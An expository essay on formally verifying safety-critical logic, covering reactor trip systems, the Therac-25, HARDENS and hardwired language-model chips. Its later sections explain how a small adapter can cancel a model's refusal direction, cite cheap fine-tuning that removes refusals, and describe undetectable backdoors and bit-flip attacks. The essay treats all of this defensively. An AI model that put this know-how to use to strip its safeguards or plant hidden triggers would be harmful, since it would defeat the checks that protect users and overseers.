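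If a crew had locked out the abort buttons and then needed to abort, NASA instead expected them to use the backup computer. Schulenberg and Weissman avoided any procedure that relied on the backup, because a future landing might go ahead without a working one. The backup did fail on Apollo 14, but the crew no longer needed it by then, as the lunar module was already returning to the command module.

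## Reactor shutdown systems: proving small fixed logic correct

Apollo 14's abort monitor read only one set of contacts in a button, so a sliver of metal could have aborted the landing. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system reads several sensors for each quantity it monitors and shuts down the reactor when enough of them show an unsafe value. Its logic is also small enough that engineers have proved much of it correct.

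A shutdown system, also called a reactor trip system, monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure. If a reading crosses a limit, called a setpoint, the system trips the reactor, meaning it stops the nuclear chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core, and a trip cuts power to the magnets so that the rods fall in. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards and needs cooling, but stopping the chain reaction is a safe response to almost any fault in the plant, so the logic only has to decide when to trip. An Apollo abort was harder because a program then had to fly the spacecraft back to orbit.

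*Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes how the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, Canada, separates control from shutdown. A control computer regulates the reactor, while two shutdown systems monitor it and can shut it down. Engineers can keep the shutdown logic small because it does nothing else, and a fault in the control computer should not disable it.

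This holds only if the systems are independent. Birla and Carte (2025), in *From abstract performance-based regulatory requirements to verifiable engineering requirements*, warn that networks and other shared resources now connect plant systems that safety analyses treat as independent. Both work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, but the views are their own.

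### A treatment machine without separate interlocks

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, lacked this separation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, also designed Darlington's reactors. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam whatever the software did. The Therac-25 dropped many of them and relied for safety on the same software that ran the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died.

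The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

In an investigation of the accidents published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the last overdose to a single variable. The software checked the turntable's position only if this variable was not zero, and a setup routine added 1 to the variable every time it ran. Because the variable had only eight bits, it returned to 0 on every 256th pass, and the software skipped the check. An operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button at one of those moments, and the machine fired with the turntable out of place.

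A switch on the turntable, wired to the beam's power supply, could have prevented this. The interlock's two yes/no inputs would have been whether the software was requesting the strong beam and whether the target was in place. Of the four possible combinations, only a request for the strong beam without the target in place would have been dangerous.

A different software error had caused two earlier overdoses in Texas. The Therac-20, an older model, had the same error, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so the error only blew some fuses. Years of use on the older machine had made the software look safer than it was. After the accidents, the maker gave the Therac-25 hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

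### Voting among four channels

A shutdown system should also avoid tripping without cause. Lawford and Wassyng point out that false trips are expensive, because coal or gas plants have to replace the lost electricity. Designers therefore give the system several channels, each with its own sensors and logic, and use a vote among them to decide whether to trip. Darlington's shutdown systems have three channels each. Another common design has four and trips the reactor if at least two signal a trip.

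Each of the four channels either signals a trip or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns.

| Channels calling for a trip | Number of patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | no trip |
| one | 4 | no trip |
| two | 6 | trip |
| three | 4 | trip |
| four | 1 | trip |

The reactor trips in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 patterns and keeps running in the other five. For channels A, B, C and D, a circuit can compute this by checking the six pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. It trips the reactor if both channels in any pair signal a trip.

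Suppose the designer leaves out the pair CD. The circuit gives the wrong answer only when C and D call for a trip and A and B do not, because any third channel would complete another pair. It is right in the other 15 of the 16 patterns, so a few tests could easily miss the mistake. Checking all 16 patterns is a design proof and is certain to find the mistake.

US rules require that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function", as the NRC's 2010 *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* notes. The vote meets this requirement when one channel fails. If D never calls for a trip, any two of the other three channels can still cause one. If D always calls for a trip, only one other channel is needed, which makes false trips more likely but keeps the reactor protected.

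Voting also makes both kinds of error much rarer, if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing an emergency and the same chance of signaling a trip falsely. The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels miss it, which happens about 4 times in a billion. It trips falsely only if at least two channels signal a trip falsely, which happens about 6 times in a million.

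But all four channels may run the same program. If an error makes that program miss 1 emergency in 10,000, this shared failure is 25,000 times as likely as three independent failures, and adding more channels that run it won't help. Testing is not enough to rule out such a rare error. A program that fails in 1 emergency out of 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take three million tests. In *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, Rushby puts the practical limit of testing at failure rates of about 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of a lower failure rate, engineers need either very strong analysis, such as a proof, or channels with different software.

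NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* describes a protection platform called HIPS, which runs on FPGAs and contains no software in its operating logic. When a technician takes a channel out of service for maintenance, a switch replaces its vote with a forced trip or a bypass. The voting circuit stays the same, so the 16-pattern check still applies. After a forced trip, one more vote trips the reactor, while after a bypass, two of the remaining three channels have to vote to trip.

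HIPS keeps its setpoints in rewritable memory, as Apollo kept its abort flag, but unlike the flag, the setpoints can be changed only with physical access. Technicians must first turn a switch that takes the module out of service, and a module in service uses a copy of the setpoints that it loaded when it started.

### Darlington: requirements as tables

Darlington's shutdown systems were the first in Canada to use computers. Ontario Hydro, the utility, wrote the software without planning to prove anything about it. To get permission to operate the station, it then had to work backwards from the finished program and write exact specifications of the requirements and the code. Critics of the method still cite how hard and expensive this was. Lawford and Wassyng blame the decision to write the specifications after the code, and argue that no other formal method would have done better on a finished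 program.

In the 1990s, the utility redesigned the software and made proof part of development from the start. The main computer in each channel of the first shutdown system had 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Its program had about 40,000 lines including comments, most of them in FORTRAN. Even if every input had been a yes or no, there would have been more than 10^25 possible combinations.

The engineers wrote the requirements as tables, in which each row gives a condition and the result. A simple table for one channel might look like this:

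| Temperature | Channel's output |
|---|---|
| 310 °C or above | trip |
| above 305 °C and below 310 °C | same as before |
| 305 °C or below | no trip |

The middle row keeps the output from switching back and forth when the temperature hovers around 310 °C.

Such a table must be complete, with a row for every possible temperature, and its rows must not overlap. If the top row were "above 310 °C", no row would cover exactly 310 °C. If the middle row included 310 °C, two rows would cover it. A program can find both mistakes without any information about reactors, but it cannot show that 310 °C is a safe limit, which is a question for validation.

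Lawford and Wassyng stress that the plant's own experts could read the tables. In many other projects, a specialist writes a separate formal version of the requirements that nobody else understands, and it goes out of date once the specialist leaves. At Darlington, the proof tools took their input from the same Word documents that everyone on the project used.

### Comparing the software with the requirements

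The requirements concern physical quantities such as temperature, but a program works with numbers from a sensor. In Lawford and Wassyng's example, a sensor turns a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvins into 3.4 volts, a converter turns the voltage into the whole number 2,785, and the software turns that number back into 500 kelvins.

The engineers had to show that two ways of getting from the temperature to the output agree. One applies the requirements directly to the real temperature. The other goes through the sensor, the software and the output hardware. In symbols:

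REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

REQ stands for the requirements, IN for the sensor and converter, SOF for the software and OUT for the output hardware. The small circle means "applied after", so IN is applied first on the right-hand side.

In the example, the software's value is 0.3 kelvins too low. If the limit were 500.2 kelvins, the requirements would call for a trip, but the software would not trigger one. The specification therefore needed tolerances, which state how large a measurement error is acceptable.

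Proving the whole equation at once would have been too difficult, so the engineers divided it up. They handled the input and output conversions separately, took one output at a time, and split each calculation into blocks. One block might compare the temperature with its limit, for example, and the next might combine the result with other conditions. For each block, they had to prove that matching inputs in the requirements and the design lead to matching outputs. If this is true of every block in a chain, it is also true of the whole chain. They also had to supply a cross-reference showing which quantity in the design corresponded to which one in the requirements.

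The engineers used PVS, a program that checks and partly automates mathematical proofs, to verify about 70% of the more than 200 blocks. The rest involved timing or the order in which parts of the program ran, and the engineers argued for those by hand. They compared the code with the design using mathematics and tests, and also tested the code directly against the requirements.

The engineers repeated by hand everything they had done with the proof tools, because a mistake in a tool could have hidden a mistake in the software. Regulators also give little credit to a tool when nothing else would catch its errors. The tools still saved work later, because after any change to the documents the engineers could rerun all the block proofs overnight and see which ones no longer worked. Without proofs, even a minor change could require another expensive round of testing and review.

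Lawford and Wassyng call the redesign a success but give no figure for its cost. The budget did not cover tools for the harder properties, including timing and tolerances, and the regulator did not require them.

### HARDENS: a demonstration trip system

In August 2021 the NRC hired Galois, a company in Portland, Oregon, to show how such methods could support its reviews of digital systems. The contract was worth $149,987, according to *Assessment of Model-Based Systems Engineering Processes in a Regulatory Review Context* (2021), a notice on SAM Daily, which republishes US government contract announcements. The project was called HARDENS (High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety). The NRC had asked for a digital model of a protection system. Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?* reports that the company also built a working demonstrator,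 in nine months.

The demonstrator monitors temperature, pressure and how close the cooling water is to boiling. It has four channels with a two-out-of-four vote for each kind of trip, and an operator can also trip it by hand. The channels must not interfere with one another, and the system's self-tests must not interfere with a trip.

Galois developed the system through a series of increasingly detailed descriptions, and *HARDENS*, the project's public code repository, documents them. Engineers first turned the requirements in the NRC's English text and industry standards into exact statements. They then modeled the whole system in Cryptol, a language for writing mathematical specifications that a computer can run. For the critical parts, a tool generated both software and circuit designs from this model, and programmers wrote additional versions by hand. The software was to run on a chip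 with three processor cores, which the engineers configured on an FPGA. The cores follow RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

| Part | What Galois checked | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | they are complete and consistent, and some system could meet them | proof |
| Cryptol model | it meets the requirements | proof and automated checks |
| Critical software, generated and handwritten | each version matches the model and the other versions | proof |
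| Processor core | it carries out instructions as the RISC-V standard defines them | proof |
| Chip with three cores | it behaves as the model predicts | tests |
| Complete system | it responds correctly in normal and abnormal situations | tests |

The proofs covered the critical parts, but the engineers relied on tests to show that the parts worked together. Each core could be correct, for example, while the circuit connecting them delivered a message to the wrong core. The project also left out security engineering, as its leader, Kiniry, notes in *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)*, so its proofs address mistakes and faults but give no assurance against someone trying to defeat the system.

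Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, describes an outside team's attempt to arrange the project's evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The team found that not everything was complete and that some of the evidence existed only as instructions for generating it. It also questioned whether every step from one description to the next had a proof, or whether somebody had just rewritten one in the language of the other, and it had doubts about the specifications of the handwritten display and self-test software. Bloomfield allows that some of these doubts may come from misunderstandings or the project's small scope.

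The NRC has not concluded that HARDENS would be acceptable in a reactor, and Bloomfield's study was not meant to decide this. In *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), five NRC staff members, treat HARDENS as a proof of concept. They say the gaps are mostly in supporting evidence and that research to fill them is under way. They hope to show that such methods can provide enough assurance faster and more cheaply, "contrary to popular belief". The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* lists criteria for judging safety cases for digital protection systems, which the NRC published in September 2025.

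Galois says the NRC wants to cut the cost of building and certifying a control room from $500 million to a tenth of that. HARDENS is weak evidence that this is possible, because nobody has taken the demonstrator through licensing or installed it in a plant.

### Errors that the proofs do not cover

A proof takes the requirements as given, but writing them as exact statements helps people find mistakes in them. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a similar project at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, where an interlock system keeps people out of areas with dangerous radiation. The system has too many possible configurations to test them all. Engineers from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, verified the system's program against formal requirements. Writing those requirements removed ambiguities, and the verification revealed discrepancies in the program,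 which the developers corrected.

But somebody still has to think of each danger before writing a requirement for it. Birla and Carte describe the trip function as relatively simple logic, yet they list ambiguous requirements among the main challenges. They also point out that failing to find more uncontrolled hazards does not mean that none exist.

Faulty sensors can defeat correct logic too, as Apollo 14's button nearly did, and the NRC's evaluation of HIPS does not cover them. Two-out-of-four voting protects against one bad thermometer, but if a technician has calibrated all four to read 10 degrees too low, their readings will match and the reactor will trip too late. Measuring pressure as well can help, since the same accident may affect both temperature and pressure.

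Engineers try to limit shared design errors by building redundant systems in different ways. Darlington's two shutdown systems differed in hardware, programming language, development team and method of stopping the reactor. However, the three main computers within each system were identical.

HIPS can use two types of FPGA from different manufacturers, with different design tools. The Oconee plant in South Carolina chose this arrangement for a system that shuts off water to a damaged steam generator (Smith 2026, *HIPS Safety I&C Platform*). Smith, who works for the company that makes HIPS, acknowledges that engineers derived both types of board from the same high-level description of the logic, so an error in that description could appear in both. HARDENS has the same weakness, since its generated and handwritten software both follow the Cryptol model.

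### Checking the tools

A proof about a design is useful only if the tools that turn the design into a working device preserve what the engineers proved. The NRC's FPGA guidelines warn that design tools have sometimes removed redundancy that engineers added deliberately. For example, a tool that tries to save space may merge three identical copies of a circuit into one. The device then gives the same answers as before until the remaining copy fails. The guidelines add that FPGAs, contrary to a common belief, are not inherently safer than processors running software, and that even a fairly simple FPGA design usually has too many cases to test completely. Checking the manufactured chip is a separate problem that requires physical inspection.

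*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome, a French reactor company, checks every translation of safety logic into code for its TELEPERM XS protection platform. Engineers draw the logic as a diagram of connected blocks, each doing a simple job such as adding two numbers. One program translates the diagram into the programming language C. A second program checks that the C code contains exactly the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs. The two programs must not share any code, because the same mistake in both could keep the check from catching an error.

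A compiler called CompCert then translates the C program into the processor's instructions. Its developers have proved that this translation preserves what the program does, and a proof checker verifies their proof each time somebody builds the compiler. The proof does not cover every part of CompCert. One unproved step expanded instructions for copying blocks of memory, and Berard and Kreckel replaced most of it with a proved version. Their improvements, together with a change to the C generator, nearly doubled the speed of the copying code on real Framatome hardware. The company has not yet added them to its product.

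Even with these proofs, Berard and Kreckel expect plants to keep testing the complete system. They see more benefit from the proofs when engineers later want to make a small change. Such uses of proof are still unusual. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, a 2026 experience report on software that generates monitors, finds few examples of formal methods successfully deployed in safety-critical practice.

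AI could reduce the effort of writing the proofs, though Berard and Kreckel do not report any such saving. A proof checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but it cannot detect that a formal specification means something other than the English sentence it came from. In 2024, Bloomfield's team used a language model to translate safety claims from English into formal logic, and about 4% of the translations were wrong.

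## Language models built into silicon: weights that cannot change

In February 2026 Taalas, a company in Toronto, presented HC1, a chip with a language model built into its wiring. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. HC1 uses mask ROM to store the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Changing a weight requires making another chip, so the weights are as permanent as the instructions in Apollo's rope memory.

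HC1 is as permanent as hardwired safety logic, but it lacks the small size and exact specification that let engineers prove such logic correct. The voting logic in a reactor's shutdown system has 16 cases, and engineers can state the right answer for each. The Llama weights in HC1 came from training, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

### How HC1 stores the weights

Most AI chips keep the weights in rewritable memory and repeatedly move them to the arithmetic circuits as the model runs. HC1 stores each weight where the chip uses it. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Ljubisa Bajic, co-founder and chief executive of Taalas, says a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them.

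Taalas keeps its method secret, but a simple scheme shows how wiring can multiply an input by a fixed weight. A three-bit weight has eight possible values, say the whole numbers from −4 to 3. If the input is 5, a shared circuit can compute all eight products, from −20 to 15, and put each on its own line. A weight of 3 is then a connection to the line that carries 15, so the position of the connection stores the weight, as in core rope memory.

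Taalas changes only two layers of metal wiring to build a different model into the chip. The chip has more than 100 layers in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it can go from a new model's weights to working circuit cards in two months, about as long as Raytheon's workers needed to wire one rope module.

Apollo's rope memory held 589,824 bits. HC1 holds about 24 billion at three bits per weight, about 40,000 times as many. The actual total is higher because some weights have six bits, as Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimeters, close to the largest that the factory's equipment can make in one piece.

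Meta published the weights as 16-bit numbers, so Taalas had to round them heavily. Bajic acknowledges that this made the model's answers somewhat worse. Because HC1 contains a less precise version of Meta's model, any findings from tests of the original need to be checked again on the chip.

Taalas fixed the weights to make the model fast and cheap, and did not present this as a safety measure. The company claims a speed of 17,000 tokens per second per user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 in a trial of the public chatbot. The cost and power comparisons come only from the company's own tests.

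### What stays rewritable

HC1 also contains SRAM, a fast rewritable memory. Part of it holds the model's intermediate results from the conversation so far, including those from any instructions the operator puts before the user's question. The same fixed weights can therefore be used for a mathematics tutor in one conversation and a sales assistant in the next.

SRAM can also hold low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behavior. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. An adapter adds a second term:

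output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

The table *A* reduces the input to a few numbers, and *B* expands them back into a full-length list. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so a square table *W* has about 16.8 million weights. If *A* produces 16 numbers, *A* and *B* together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as *W*. The weights in *W* stay as manufactured, but the next layer receives the sum of the outputs of *W* and *B*.

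Such a small addition can remove a model's safety training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that whether the models refused harmful requests depended largely on a single direction in these lists of numbers. When the researchers removed that direction from each layer's output, the models complied with most harmful requests and lost little of their ability.

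They did this by editing the weights, but an adapter can produce the same effect without changing them. Suppose a layer's output has only two numbers and the refusal direction is the first of them. If *Wx* is (3, 4), the adapter has to add (−3, 0), which leaves (0, 4). It can cancel the first number for every input, because that number is always a weighted sum of the input's numbers, with the same weights each time. *A* computes that sum and *B* subtracts it. The adapter needs only one intermediate number per layer, compared with 16 in the example above.

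Simon Lermen and colleagues had already trained adapters for this purpose in 2023. For less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight Llama model to about 1% on two tests. Permanent weights therefore do little to limit a model if an attacker can load an adapter. Similarly, Apollo 14's permanent instructions did not keep the abort monitor working once the crew had changed the data it read.

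A designer could leave out the adapter memory, but the maker would then have to replace the chips to correct a fault. Putting the memory behind a physical switch, as the HIPS reactor platform does with its setpoints, would let people with access to the machine correct faults. Neither design would stop a user from prompting the model to do something harmful, since that takes only text.

### From Taalas to AMD

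At the launch, Bajic announced a mid-sized model on HC1 chips for the spring and a much larger one on a second generation, HC2, for the winter. An HC2 chip is meant to hold about 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Taalas planned to connect its cards through a server's ordinary expansion slots. A content check would then have to cover every card, because swapping one would change the model, much as swapping a rope module changed Apollo's program.

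AMD (2026), one of the largest processor makers, announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The purchase closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions.

AMD plans to build systems that combine the technology with its graphics processors, which run any model from rewritable memory, but it has not given a date. In such a system, the fixed model's permanence would not prevent a rewritable model in the same rack from taking a dangerous action.

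### What a content check says about behavior

In principle, a content check works on HC1 as it did on the ropes. If a tester can feed numbers to one layer at a time, an input with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else makes that layer output one column of its weights. The tester can read out the whole table by repeating this for every position. A computer can then quickly compare the 24 billion bits with the intended ones.

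The tester can also reduce the bits to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of perhaps 256 bits. Designers of hash functions try to make it infeasible to find different contents with the same fingerprint. A hash would reveal sabotage as well as accidents, including two swapped words, which the sums in Apollo's self-test could miss.

A chip that passes contains the intended model. What testers learn about one chip then applies to every other chip with the same bits, adapters and instructions. If the model runs on a server where anyone with the right password can replace the weights, the test results may be out of date the next day.

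But the check gives no information about how the model answers prompts the testers never tried. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^51 possible prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts are often much longer. If the intended weights make the model answer some of them with dangerous advice, a chip that reproduces those weights perfectly will give that advice every time.

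### Proofs about learned weights

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, and used it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. One property they checked was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft.

The researchers had to replace those words with numbers. The other aircraft had to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on nearly the opposite heading, with both aircraft above certain speeds. Reluplex proved the rule for most of the 45 networks. For a different rule, it found a case where a network gave the wrong advice.

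The same work contains a proof that checking such properties is NP-complete for networks whose neurons pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero. The reason is that these networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "*a* or *b* or *c*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A neuron can compute

max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

This is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so subtracting it from 1 gives the truth of the condition. If a puzzle has 100 conditions of this type, some of which may contain "not", a network can add up all 100 results. Its output reaches 100 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. (Additional neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

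A tool that could always quickly determine whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. Many scheduling, routing and design problems can be turned into such puzzles, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle in the worst case.

This result is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how hard any particular network is to check. Hardwired logic can be just as difficult, because a circuit of ordinary logic gates can encode the same puzzles. A reactor's trip logic is easy to check because it is small and simply organized, but a large circuit with a complicated structure might be as hard to check as a network.

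The 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe gives an idea of what proof tools now attempt. The table adds Llama for comparison.

| Network | Weights | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | no "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches head-on |
| Classifier of handwritten digits | 575,000 | no wrong answer for any image in a given set |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | small changes to a labelled picture do not change the answer |
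| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | no agreed statement of "safe" |

Llama has 58 times as many weights as the large image classifier, but the number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The range of inputs the property covers matters just as much, so a tool may succeed on a big network if only a few pixels can vary.

### Proofs that survive rounding

Many of these proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a chip rounds at almost every step. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) explain how a correct proof can fail as a result. Their example is a robot that drives towards a wall and chooses a new speed at regular intervals.

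If the interval is half a second and the robot is 1 meter from the wall, any speed up to 2 meters per second is safe, because the robot covers at most 1 meter before it can choose a new speed. If rounding raises the speed from 2 to 2.01 meters per second, the robot covers 1.005 meters and hits the wall.

Braking earlier does not solve the problem if the robot can only drive forwards. Small errors can carry it closer each time, and once it touches the wall, even a chosen speed of zero might come out as 0.01. The robot has to be able to reverse. It can then choose its speed *v* so that

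*p* − *T*(*v* + *δ*) ≥ 0

where *p* is the distance to the wall, *T* is the interval and *δ* is the largest possible error. At 1 meter with an error of up to 0.01, this allows 1.99 meters per second. At the wall it requires the robot to back away at 0.01 or faster.

Teuber and colleagues treat the general problem as a game in which one player, the good demon, chooses the control actions and another, the bad angel, chooses the errors. They first check that the demon can keep the system safe as long as the angel's errors stay within a stated limit. Then they prove that the network always follows such a strategy. Finally, a program works out how many bits each number in the calculation needs to keep the total rounding error within that limit. The result can run on an FPGA.

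They applied the method to car cruise control and to a system that tells aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. One cruise control design could not tolerate errors in its output, although Teuber had earlier helped prove it safe with exact numbers. After changing the design, they proved it safe for an unlimited time, as long as the errors stay within the limit and the car moves as the equations describe.

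HC1 rounds its weights far more coarsely than this. A proof about the chip would have to start from its rounded weights, since a proof about Meta's original would not carry over. Rounding does not make verification easier. Teuber and colleagues note that verifying networks with rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

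A buyer who cannot prove that a model is safe may also be unable to find anything harmful that a dishonest maker put into it. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a bank might hire a firm to train a network that decides on loans, and the firm could then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

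One way to hide a backdoor works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The maker has a secret key that can sign any text, and anyone can check a signature without the key. The maker adds a part to the network that checks for a valid signature in fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the numbers. If there is one, the network gives the answer the maker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it would without the added part. A tester who can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

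Someone who examines the weights might still notice the added part. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. In these networks, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, the buyer would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

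The second construction also limits proof tools. A sound tool never certifies that a backdoored network keeps its answer under changes as large as the trigger, because that would be false. If an efficient sound tool could usually certify the networks without a backdoor, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So no efficient sound tool can be expected to certify networks of this kind, even when they have no backdoor.

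The theorem does not show that any existing model has a backdoor, and its strongest form does not cover networks like Llama, whose layers are all trained. Andis Draguns and colleagues came closer to that case in 2024 by building a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network most language models use. An inspector with access to the weights has no practical way to find the trigger, but might notice something odd.

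Several researchers have responded by trying to make the backdoor harmless instead of detecting it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that this is possible when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 instead of 21 when the input is 7. To get the answer for 7 without entering it, the user picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to 7 to get 12. The user then asks the model about 12 and 5, gets 36 and 15, and subtracts to get 21. The maker cannot exploit the trigger because the model never receives it. The method depends on knowing that the right answers follow such a pattern, and nobody has found one for good answers to questions in English.

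In the same year, another group, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, asked whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. They proved that this is feasible for functions that are easy to learn from examples, if the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is not feasible for logic circuits in general.

Building a backdoored model into silicon would preserve the backdoor. A content check would pass, because the backdoor is part of the intended bits.

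### No specification for "safe"

People have proved narrow properties of small neural networks with learned weights, for all inputs in stated ranges, and in some cases for the whole machine that the network steers. But nobody has an agreed specification of "safe" for a large language model, so even a very fast proof tool would have no definition of safety to check the model against.

This is difficult partly because harm depends on facts outside the text. A paragraph about the lethal dose of a medicine may help a nurse prevent an accident or someone else commit a murder, and both may send the model the same prompt. A rule that covers only the model's output cannot allow the answer for the nurse and forbid it for the other person. By contrast, the five inputs in the ACAS Xu rule describe everything the rule needs to mention.

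A rule for a language model can be exact if it is narrow enough, such as a rule that the model never output a particular password. But a few lines of code that filter the model's output can enforce that rule, and proving the filter correct is much easier than proving anything about 8 billion weights. The filter would still let through text that describes the password without spelling it out.

### Errors in stored weights

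Fixing the weights protects them from damage, and even very small damage can have severe effects. In a signed 8-bit whole number, the leftmost bit stands for −128. A weight of 5 is 00000101, and flipping the leftmost bit turns it into −123. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which 13 well-chosen flips among 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Fewer than ten flips can ruin a language model with a billion weights.

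An attacker can change bits in a computer's memory without opening the machine. Dense rewritable memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly reading the same rows can make charge leak from neighboring rows. A program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, on memory that belongs to another program on the same computer. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer works on a graphics processor's memory, where flipping a single bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

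HC1's mask ROM has no charge to leak, so this attack cannot change its weights. Software updates, intruders and the model itself cannot change them either. A drop in voltage or a burst of radiation might still corrupt the chip's calculations or the contents of its SRAM, including any adapter stored there. As with the ropes, the ROM's contents would remain intact, and the chip could restart from them.

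Most models will continue to run from rewritable memory, and BARE-AI is a proposal for protecting them. Counters in the chip record statistics about each layer's output, such as the share of values close to zero. A small detector compares these statistics with those from the undamaged model and raises an alarm or stops the chip if they differ too much. It can also identify the layers that seem affected and reset their most extreme weights to each layer's average.

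The detector was right in up to 98% of cases for image models and in 74% to 95% for language models. Repairs brought image models almost back to their original accuracy but helped language models only partly. These results come from a simulation on a graphics processor, in which the detector combined three large classifiers. The chip would use a different detector, a much smaller network trained to imitate those classifiers. Rahaman and colleagues estimated that this smaller detector would add less than 4% to area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to delay.

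An attacker who can flip bits in the weights might try to flip bits in the monitor instead. Rahaman and colleagues answer that the monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it can sit inside the chip in memory that is not vulnerable to Rowhammer, whereas the weights are too large to fit there and have to be stored outside the chip.

Because the monitor is small, protecting it further also takes little extra hardware. Its detector takes up 0.043 square millimeters, so two more copies for a majority vote would add 0.086 square millimeters, compared with 1,630 for two more copies of HC1. A common error-correcting code adds 8 bits to every 64, which lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. This adds 512 bytes for a monitor with 4 kilobytes and a gigabyte for 8 billion 8-bit weights.

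The argument is sound for full copies, which nobody would want to make of a large model. It is weaker for error correction, which takes an extra 12.5% of memory in both cases, and many servers already set that memory aside. Codes that correct several flips at once have more overhead, and an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can try to cause more flips than a low-overhead code can correct.

Rahaman and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the chip or take over the trusted firmware that configures the monitor. They acknowledge that a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip.

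BARE-AI's monitor is itself a learned network, with only 28 neurons. Proof tools could easily handle a network that small, but somebody would first have to state exactly which statistics indicate damage, and the designers trained a network because they had no such rule. The monitor also detects only changes in how the model normally runs. If an undamaged model gives dangerous advice, its statistics are normal and the monitor does nothing.

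## Simple safety monitors for machines run by neural networks

BARE-AI's monitor looks for damage inside a network. Engineers can instead monitor the machine that the network controls. For a robot in a corridor, the monitor may need only the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, and engineers can state exactly which combinations of the two are dangerous.

### The Simplex architecture

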